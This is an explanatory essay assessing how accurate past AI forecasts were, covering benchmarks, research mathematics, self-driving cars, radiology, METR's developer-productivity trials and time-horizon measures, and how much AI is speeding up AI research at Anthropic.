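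Olympiad gold came from reasoning models, which first became public in September 2024. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold standard with general models that solved five of the six problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Huang and Yang's pipeline also solved five using publicly available models, so better software around a model was another way to get the same result. If reasoning models count as integration, the forecasters failed to anticipate a combination of parts that were mostly available in 2022. Someone who considers it a discovery that the combination worked so well would excuse them.

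These forecasters were too optimistic about two other technologies, so a general habit of caution cannot explain their errors about AI. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

### "What 2026 Looks Like"

Daniel Kokotajlo published a much better forecast in August 2021, the month Steinhardt's contest opened. *What 2026 Looks Like* is a short imagined history of each year from 2022. Kokotajlo expected companies to build many applications from large models and libraries of prompts in 2023. He expected most of them not to work yet, but some to start working in 2024. He thought the companies would then spend their money on fine-tuning and distilling models instead of training much larger ones. In his account of 2025, developers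 put a pretrained model inside a larger system and train the whole system with reinforcement learning to act as an agent.

That is close to what happened. OpenAI's pretraining loss stayed nearly flat from 2023 to late 2025, while post-training and tools produced most of the gains. His figure of about 5 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest training run in 2024 was also reasonable.

At least one of his forecasts was too slow. He expected AI to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero finished in the top 10% of players in an online league in November 2022. Cicero combined a language model with a planning program, so he underestimated how soon such a system would work even though he was thinking about systems built from several parts. But he expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to divide the internet far more than they have.

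Thinking about assembled systems probably did help him, because he had to say what developers would do with a model after training it, which extrapolating compute or benchmark scores doesn't require. But he also extrapolated compute carefully, and people remember this scenario, out of many, because it turned out well. Without similar scenarios to compare, we cannot tell how much of its success came from the method.

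### Yearly surveys since 2025

Forecasts for 2025 were fairly accurate, at least among people who already expected rapid progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* (2026) reviews a survey of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. The median forecasts were almost exactly right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. They were too low on OSWorld, a test of computer use (60% forecast, 72.6% actual), and too high on SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual).

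The forecasters' largest benchmark error was on Cybench, where they expected 62% and the best system reached 82%. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast 55% for January 2026 with a simple harness and 66% with the best public ones. Allowing for better harnesses closed 11 of the 27 points between the simple-harness forecast and the actual result. The other 16 points must have come from better models or from harnesses that improved faster than the trend.

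The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025, surveys experts, superforecasters and the public every month. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares some of the panel's forecasts, and his own as a member, with actual results. He expected a top score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel expected. The best system scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, he predicted 23% by the end of 2026, also well above average, but the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025.

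Panel members' forecasts were again too slow when they could see recent trends. In April and May 2026 the organisers asked how long a task AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, on METR's measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters, compared with 1.5 hours at the time. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so one new model had already achieved most of the increase they predicted by the end of the year.

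The biggest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in about 2054. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) were more optimistic, giving a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formally validating the result could take several years. He had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. By October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

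Forecasters also underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. The 2025 survey's median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey. Epoch AI calculates that threefold growth from the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, but revenue grew 4.8-fold. Revenue depends on deployment as well as capability, so these forecasters also underestimated the speed of one form of deployment. But Todd and most of the panel correctly expected little effect on employment or GDP by now.

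### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI agents can do freelance work that clients have paid for, such as animations, architectural drawings and small games. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects, half of which had taken professionals more than 11 hours. An agent passes a project if evaluators decide that a client would find its work at least as good as the professional's. The best agent at the time passed 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

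Only people who expected the low first score to stay low made a forecasting error here, because the score itself was not a forecast. Earlier benchmarks gave some reason to doubt that it would stay low. Scores near zero are easier to compare as odds of success (the share of successes divided by the share of failures).

| Benchmark | Rise in score | Time | Growth in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA, a test of predicting words | 7.3% to 49% | Under a year | 12-fold |
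| MATH | 6.9% to 50.3% | 16 months | 14-fold |
| FrontierMath | 2.0% to 40.7% | About a year | 34-fold |
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% to 41.3% | 13 months | 27-fold |

If the odds of success grew 12-fold to 34-fold from a score of 2.5%, the new score would be between 24% and 47%, and the actual result falls within that range. The comparison benefits from hindsight because it leaves out hard benchmarks that stayed hard. Still, it suggests that a forecaster could have expected something like the actual result without knowing how developers would achieve it. Each result measures the whole agent, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from better models and how much from better tools. Acceptable work in a test also does not mean that clients have started to hire agents instead of freelancers.

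### What forecasters said they were weighing

Forecasters seldom mention combining known parts in their published explanations. A few dozen of the 421 people in the 2025 survey explained their forecasts. On Cybench, many either stressed the difficulty of the tasks and didn't extend the existing trend, or thought companies would avoid publishing a high score because it would draw attention to the risk of cyberattacks. People with more optimistic forecasts for RE-Bench cited reasoning models, fast feedback and companies' efforts to do well on such tasks. On revenue, many simply assumed it would keep doubling or tripling each year.

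One participant in the 2022 tournament reasoned from earlier mistakes, citing Steinhardt's results and taking them "as a warning to not underestimate future progress". In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster predicts the deployment of self-driving taxis with little need for a theory of the technology. He extends a yearly doubling, then considers whether an accident could lead regulators to interrupt it.

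Todd gives the most useful explanation of why his own forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas. That expectation comes close to assuming that a missing ability needs a separate breakthrough.

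Of these explanations, only Steinhardt's lists the parts and puts a number on each. Forecasters who don't mention integration haven't necessarily neglected it, since the trends they extend already include it. Attention to integration also doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Cotra had written about "schlep" in 2023 and came third in the 2025 survey, yet she reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that by early March her January forecast for METR's time horizon already looked clearly too conservative.

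The silence may also have a cultural cause. *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, satirises researchers who dismiss each new result as "just 'engineering'" once somebody has achieved it. Satire is weak evidence of what people believe, but LeCun's comments on ChatGPT were close to the attitude Branwen describes.

### Did forecasters underestimate spending instead?

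Forecasts could have been too slow because companies spent more than forecasters expected, even if forecasters correctly judged what each dollar would achieve. This probably explains part of the error on MMLU, where most of the gain came from scale. It doesn't explain the error on MATH, where a budget like GPT-3's was enough to score 43%.

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) offers a broader test, using 69 resolved questions from a contest that began around 2020. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute. If they had only misjudged spending, both errors should have been in the same direction. However, the compute questions covered the price of graphics chips and the world's largest supercomputers, most of which do not train AI. Those questions are little guide to how much AI companies would spend on a training run,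 so misjudged spending could still explain some of the other misses.

### Did they extrapolate too cautiously?

Forecasters' caution about extending trends explains more of the recent errors. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend, but that result covers all 38 resolved questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events.

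Scores near zero are especially easy to extrapolate badly. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 2% to 4% in six months while the underlying ability improves steadily. If the score follows an S-curve, the odds of success will keep doubling every six months:

2%, 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57%

A forecaster who starts at 2% and adds 2 points every six months will expect 14% after three years, but the steady improvement gives 57%. Todd says he made this kind of mistake in early 2025 and that his forecasts improved after he corrected it. Forecasters can explain and fix this kind of error without a theory of integration.

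By 2021 researchers had tested only a few models on MATH, so forecasters had hardly any trend to extend and should have given a wide range of possible scores. Hypermind's interface limited how wide a range they could enter, but this was not the main problem. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, wrote in a comment on Steinhardt's review that Minerva's score would very likely have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit.

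### Did the benchmarks become targets?

Companies work hardest on the benchmarks they advertise, so scores can rise faster than general ability. The 2021 contest fits this pattern. Progress was faster than expected on mathematics, exam questions and video, which interested large companies, but slower than expected on recognising images altered to fool the model, which interested them less.

But forecasters can allow for companies' determination to improve their benchmark scores once they know about it, and on SWE-bench Verified they allowed too much. Several forecasters cited that determination, and the median forecast was 7 points too high. The explanation also fails for some of the largest misses. Lee Sedol's moves were new, the Olympiad sets new problems each year, and nobody can train a model on the answer to an open mathematical problem.

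This explanation overlaps with integration, because working towards a target often means collecting suitable data, adding tools and combining known techniques. Lewkowycz and colleagues aimed at quantitative reasoning and put together what they needed for it, without training on MATH's own problems. A forecaster who asked in 2021 what a large company could do if it decided to work on competition mathematics would have been considering both targeted effort and integration.

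### How general was the error?

Forecasts were not always too slow. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checks a 2016 survey in which 352 experts predicted when AI would pass various milestones. Only one outcome fell outside their 90% intervals, and that forecast was too optimistic, since AI still couldn't beat people at the video game Angry Birds. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective* cites an earlier review of Metaculus that found weak evidence that forecasts about AI were too optimistic. Prieto found no overall bias in a smaller contest from 2019 and 2020. Forecasts were consistently too slow mainly on benchmarks and mathematics after 2021, when companies began to put large resources into language models.

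The causes also changed over time. Known components accounted for most of the progress on Go and MATH. Forecasters in 2022 also overlooked an obvious combination on MMLU, although scale mattered more by that point. Since 2025, the forecasters with the best records have mostly extended trends that include integration, and their errors seem to come more from doubt about whether the trend had steepened.

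| Forecast | Outcome | What made most of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Coulom, 2014: maybe ten years until a program beats a top Go player | March 2016 | Known parts combined: tree search, neural networks and self-play |
| Hypermind, 2021: 12.7% on MATH by June 2022 | 50.3% | Technical text and an existing model, plus two simple techniques from early 2022 |
| Hypermind, 2022: 72.5% on MMLU by June 2023 | 86.4% | Scale, although combining two existing systems would already have given about 74% |
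| Tournament, 2022: 2.3% to 8.6% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning, a borderline case |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: expert-level Diplomacy in 2025 | Top 10% of an online league in November 2022 | A language model joined to a planning program |
| Researchers, December 2024: a famous open mathematical problem by about 2054 | Apparently September 2026, with formal validation still to come | Better pretraining and reinforcement learning, in unknown shares |
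| Survey of 421 people: 62% on Cybench by the end of 2025 | 82% | Mostly unknown; known harness gains explain part |
| LEAP, spring 2026: 3.4 to 3.5 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 | One new model, on a trend that had become steeper |

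## Which AI forecasts were too fast, and why?

Most forecasts that turned out too slow concerned benchmarks and mathematics. Forecasts that turned out too fast were more often about AI in everyday use, where a system has to handle whatever situations arise and its failures have consequences. Self-driving cars are the best-documented case, because companies publicly announced dates and then missed them.

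### Self-driving cars

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through ordinary traffic in Austin, Texas, in a Google car with no steering wheel or pedals. Over the next few years, several companies predicted that large numbers of people would soon travel this way. The table below lists Google's project under its later name, Waymo.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
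| Ford, August 2016: a taxi service using cars without steering wheels by 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, shut down in 2022 |
| Lyft, September 2016: self-driving cars to provide most of its rides within five years | People still drove nearly all of them in 2021 |
| General Motors, November 2017: a large taxi service in 2019 | GM stopped funding its service, Cruise, in December 2024 |
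| Waymo, March 2018: enough cars for a million trips a day by 2020 | Roughly 70,000 trips a day in November 2026 |

These companies were also trying to attract investors and engineers, so the dates were partly advertising. But they spent billions of dollars on plans that depended on those dates.

A successful demonstration is weak evidence of how a self-driving car handles rare situations. A car that runs into serious trouble once every 1,000 miles will complete a 100-mile demonstration about 90% of the time. Americans drive roughly 500,000 miles for every crash the police record, so that car might need to become 500 times more reliable to match human drivers. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the software kept changing its classification of her and that its designers had not accounted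 for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Waymo's cars also compare what their sensors detect with a detailed map of lanes, kerbs and signals. Waymo has to map each new city and keep the map up to date, and roadworks can make it wrong overnight.

Even a safe car takes a long time to prove safe. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, a research institute, calculated in 2016 how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe as human drivers, who then caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

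miles = −ln(0.05) / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover the roughly 275 million miles required to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. Waymo reached about that distance without drivers only in 2026. Injuries are more common than deaths, so injury rates can be compared sooner.

Running a robotaxi service adds problems that a single car does not have. When a power cut knocked out San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars could treat the junctions as four-way stops, but some first sent remote staff a request to confirm this. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the traffic jams.

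By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But that month California barred the cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. It also issued two safety recalls. Eleven years after Mahan's ride, the cars carry paying passengers in several cities but still have trouble with unusual road layouts.

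### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said people should "stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hinton was partly right about reading images. In a Swedish trial with more than 80,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% without reducing the number of cancers found. But he was wrong about the profession. American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa in *Works in Progress*. Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors. Hinton later said that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis.

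### METR's trial of programmers

Programming should be easier to change than driving or medicine, since developers can install a new tool in minutes and need no permission to use it on their own projects. But *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that it is unclear how directly better benchmark results raise productivity once people have to fit the tools into real work.

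METR tested this with a randomised trial between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR then randomly assigned each task to either allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool, and most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Because the assignment was random, a difference in average time between the two groups of tasks should come from the tools and not from the difficulty of the work.

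Experts in economics predicted that AI would cut developers' time per task by 39%, and experts in machine learning predicted 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39% for the slowdown, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what the experts expected. The developers still believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

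The developers accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest. They also knew a great deal about their projects that nobody had written down. This was partly an integration failure, because the tools could not give the model the knowledge it needed. The result covers a small group working on familiar code, where skilled people have the least to gain from help.

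### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. The 57 developers, including ten from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result is clearly different from zero. Bowley (2026) warns in *METR's developer productivity research* against the headline that METR had found an 18% boost.

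METR was mainly concerned that the trial had probably missed much of AI's benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR's lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably also discouraged people. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer 20.

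A trial can miss a speedup if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for three of them and doesn't affect the rest. AI saves 3 hours out of 20, or 15%, but if the developer keeps those three tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found a pattern that fits this account. The overall speedup was 6%, but it was 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time, and 25% for the developer who gained most.

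Time was also hard to measure in the trial, because some developers worked on something else while an agent was busy. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, unlike those of early 2025. The experts' 39% forecast may therefore have been a year or two early rather than simply wrong, but no trial has yet confirmed this.

### More code, but not as many more products

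A 2026 study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed AI's effects beyond single tasks. It found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. If both figures applied to the same developers, they would produce 2.8 times as much code but only 1.3 times as many releases.

This is about what one would expect if writing code were only part of the job. Suppose coding takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same. A release then takes 64% + 36%/2.8, or 77%, of the time it took before, which allows 30% more releases. The study did not establish this explanation. Developers might also be writing longer code for the same features, or starting more projects they never finish.

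He et al. studied 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence that AI code is not mostly rubbish. But developers under that order could also have raised the count by splitting their work into smaller pull requests, and a change that nobody reverses is not necessarily useful.

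Kwa (2026) faced the same problem with figures from Anthropic, whose staff merged eight times as much code per day in spring 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was as good and as concise as before, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's total output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed. A forecaster who measured finished work by the amount of code would have expected a far larger gain than Kwa or his colleagues estimated.

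### Forecasts that were too fast about capability

A few recent forecasts were too fast even on benchmarks, where deployment plays no part. *AI 2027* forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, as a participant in tdo's thread pointed out, but the best score was about 75%. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having thought an eight-hour time horizon plausible by that August if developers scaled up reinforcement learning successfully. Developers did scale it up, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt found that the horizon was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about 210 days historically, so progress had sped up, but less than the more aggressive scenarios required.

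### Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies

Many forecasters now project METR's time horizon forward. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, called this measure the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Naam argues that these projections greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research.

He converts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index into a METR time horizon at 80% success, then divides it by the same model's horizon on tasks that employees gave it inside OpenAI or Google. This gives his ratios of 33 and 41. For the best model available anywhere on 1 September 2026, the projected horizon was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the internal figure at OpenAI and 177 times the one at Google. Those internal horizons are therefore about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google.

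OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. *Research acceleration* (2026) covers tasks that OpenAI researchers gave to agents, and The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports the rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows come from fitting METR's S-curve to those rates, assuming the tasks last 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the midpoints of their time ranges on a logarithmic scale).

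| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated horizon at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Estimated horizon at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But his claim that real progress is much slower than forecast depends on using an 80% success rate. The time horizon at 80% hardly changed, while the horizon at 50% doubled about every five months, faster than the seven months METR originally found on its benchmark. The 50% estimate is also more reliable, because 50% is close to the observed success rates. However, OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the year, so some of the improvement may come from people learning what to delegate.

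One of the objections Naam's essay addresses is that the index is a poor basis for the comparison, because Epoch AI did not design it to measure task length. METR's measurement of Anthropic's Mythos preview is 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, about 15 times the 12 minutes for OpenAI's model. Using this measurement instead of converting from the index more than halves the gap, although it compares models from different companies. Naam's comparison with *AI 2027* does not need the index either and gives ratios of 111 and 114, but it shows only that one scenario was too fast.

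Another objection is that some of the employees' tasks may be impossible, for example because a file is missing or the request makes no sense. If a fifth of tasks at every length were impossible, no model could do better than 80% overall. Correcting for this in the rough fit above would raise the October horizon from 16 to 44 minutes on the feasible tasks and lower Naam's ratio from 33 to about 12. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but probably not all of it.

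Anthropic might also be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. He answers that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and he calls its secrecy irresponsible. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) confirms that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot determine whether Anthropic is far ahead.

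METR and OpenAI may also be timing different kinds of people. METR times people who are new to a project, and its original study found that they took 5 to 18 times as long as the project's own maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths reflect how long its own researchers would take, a 12-minute task there might take a newcomer between one and three and a half hours. This could explain more of the gap than any other objection. The corrections overlap, so multiplying them would double-count some of the effect, but together they could account for most of the 33-fold difference.

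METR does not claim that its horizon measures all work. It expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, and found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. Results inside OpenAI are also uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that even the leading agents failed about four in ten tasks on ShellBench, a test of 100 everyday tasks set among messy emails, spreadsheets and receipts.

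Naam is therefore right that anyone who read 26.7 hours as the length of task a company could confidently delegate would have expected far too much. But his ratios do not show that the models are 33 times less capable than the benchmarks suggest. Fortune (2026) reports that more than half of the successful tasks on which OpenAI's agents spent four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. An agent that needs one correction may still save a researcher most of a day, even though it fails a test of working alone.

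### "AI as Normal Technology"

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a general explanation for forecasts like these in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They distinguish progress in methods, such as a better language model, from the development of useful products and from adoption, in which people and organisations change how they work. These stages correspond roughly to breakthroughs, integration and deployment as defined here, although much progress in methods is itself integration.

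Each stage has its own limit on how fast it can go. Researchers can test a new method on a benchmark in hours, but a product's developers may learn about rare failures only by using it, and they cannot safely start at full scale. Organisations then have to retrain staff and reorganise work, as factory owners did with the dynamo. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They think this is consistent with fast adoption by individuals. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

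In the main reply, Scott Alexander and others at the AI Futures Project argued that past technologies spread slowly because people had to work out how to use them, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of that work itself, much as a new employee learns a job. They also argued that AI could have enormous effects before most of the economy adopts it, because a company only needs to use it in its own research to build better AI.

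The two sides disagree less about present systems than this suggests. Later in 2025 they published a joint article agreeing that AI would behave like a normal technology only until it could do nearly everything people can. The evidence so far supports Narayanan and Kapoor on driving, radiology and software releases. Their view fits less well with AI companies' revenue, which grew much faster in 2025 than forecasters expected. It also fits less well with what happened after a trial in which AI slowed programmers down. Within a year, some programmers were refusing to work without it.

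### Integration, regulation, liability or demand?

Arizona offers a rough test of how much regulation delayed self-driving cars. In March 2018 the state explicitly allowed companies to operate them with nobody inside, but Waymo didn't open a driverless service to the general public there until October 2020, and then only in a few suburbs of Phoenix. Most of the delay up to that point was therefore technical. It came from the work of combining sensors, maps, software and remote staff into a dependable service, and from abilities the software still lacked.

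Regulation mattered more in California, which waited until August 2023 to let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. But California's strictest decisions also reflect technical failures. The state suspended Cruise that October after a Cruise car dragged an injured pedestrian about 20 feet, and the freeway ban of 2026 followed mistakes at a construction site. Weak demand explains little of the delay, since passengers have taken up the service in the cities where Waymo offers it.

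In radiology, liability and demand explain more of the error. Mousa reports that some malpractice insurers will not cover a diagnosis made by software alone, so a hospital still needs a doctor to sign it. When earlier digital systems made scans faster to read, doctors ordered more of them, so a tool that saves time does not necessarily reduce the number of radiologists. Part of Hinton's error was treating one task as the whole job, which neither better engineering nor lighter regulation would have corrected.

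AI research inside OpenAI is the clearest case for a technical explanation. The researchers don't need a regulator's approval to give an agent a task, and they are eager users, with median use in October worth $2,400 a day at list prices. If agents still fail more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks under these conditions, the cause must be missing ability, poor integration or unsuitable tasks. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) adds that overall progress will probably lag behind its measures of agent use, because research has many other bottlenecks.

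Programming outside the AI companies falls in between. Developers adopted the tools quickly, and the slowdown that METR measured had probably turned into a speedup within a year. The gap between code written and software released has so far lasted longer. Somebody still has to decide what to build, review the changes and find users, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang's finding on downloads suggests that low demand may keep even finished software from finding users.

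## If progress is mostly engineering, how much can AI speed it up?

AI companies have an unusual reason to want faster programming, because their programmers help build the next model. If that model is better at programming, it can help build its successor sooner, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. How soon this process could become rapid depends partly on how much of AI progress is engineering.

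If engineering takes up 80% of the time between one model and the next, and finding new ideas takes up the rest, AI that makes engineering ten times as fast would cut the total time to 28% of what it was (0.2 + 0.8/10), making progress about 3.6 times as fast. If engineering took up only 20% of the time, the same AI would make progress just 1.2 times as fast. Forecasters who underestimate the role of integration could therefore also underestimate how soon AI can speed up its own development. But treating everything as engineering could lead forecasters to expect that speedup too soon, because somebody still has to judge which ideas are worth testing, and METR found in its November tests that models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

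AI already does much of the engineering at Anthropic, where Claude writes more than 80% of merged code. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. These figures describe parts of the work, and more code doesn't mean proportionally more progress. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic warns that its eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

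### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence on a whole company comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that they could not freely use those models or Anthropic's internal systems.

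METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index, AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

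When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggested that the index may have understated what Anthropic's earlier models could do, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. If the index did understate the earlier models, part of the 1.9 comes from a baseline that was too low.

METR then guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet by itself make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw "signs of life". The speed-up therefore seems to come mainly from AI helping people do research.

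Outsiders can compare the 1.9 with public benchmark results, but Anthropic's redactions prevent them from checking the 80%, which depends almost entirely on METR's judgement. Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to avoid helping other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR took no payment for the work. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

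### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling labour

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so making them twice as productive does not make research twice as fast. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, is the source of a simple model of this:

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Progress here means the speed at which software improves, labour means research work by people or AI, and compute means the chips that run experiments. Each is measured relative to its earlier value. If AI triples labour and compute stays the same, progress is 3^0.55, or about 1.8 times as fast. If the company also doubles its compute, progress is 1.8 × 2^0.45, or about 2.5 times as fast. The exponents are rough assumptions, and the model may fail for large changes. For example, the formula implies that a thousandfold increase in labour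 would make progress 45 times as fast, but this would probably not happen if the same few chips had to run all the experiments.

Better software is also only one source of capability, because companies train larger models too. Cotra (2026) therefore argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must have sped up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

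Suppose software normally contributes 60% of progress and larger training runs contribute 40%. If training runs keep growing at their old pace, software must improve about 2.7 times as fast to double total progress, since 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2. That takes six times as much labour, according to the formula. The table applies the same assumptions to three estimates of how much AI has sped up the staff of AI companies.

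| Estimated labour speed-up | Software progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6, for research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2026 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 4, for Anthropic staff with Mythos | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 12, from informal reports by Anthropic staff using internal models | 3.9 | 2.8 |

The lowest estimate comes from *My picture of the present in AI*, which appeared shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos. It attributes the speed-up to better models, better tools and people learning to use them, so even this modest gain came partly from integration and deployment inside the companies. The estimate covers only engineering, and the speed-up for all research work would probably have been smaller.

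Redwood Research's strict definition of the fourfold gain requires AI to be as useful as letting every technical employee work four hours for each hour that passes, including time spent in meetings and thinking. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI had reached that level. Yet METR's findings imply roughly that much help by October, if about 80% of the doubling comes from AI.

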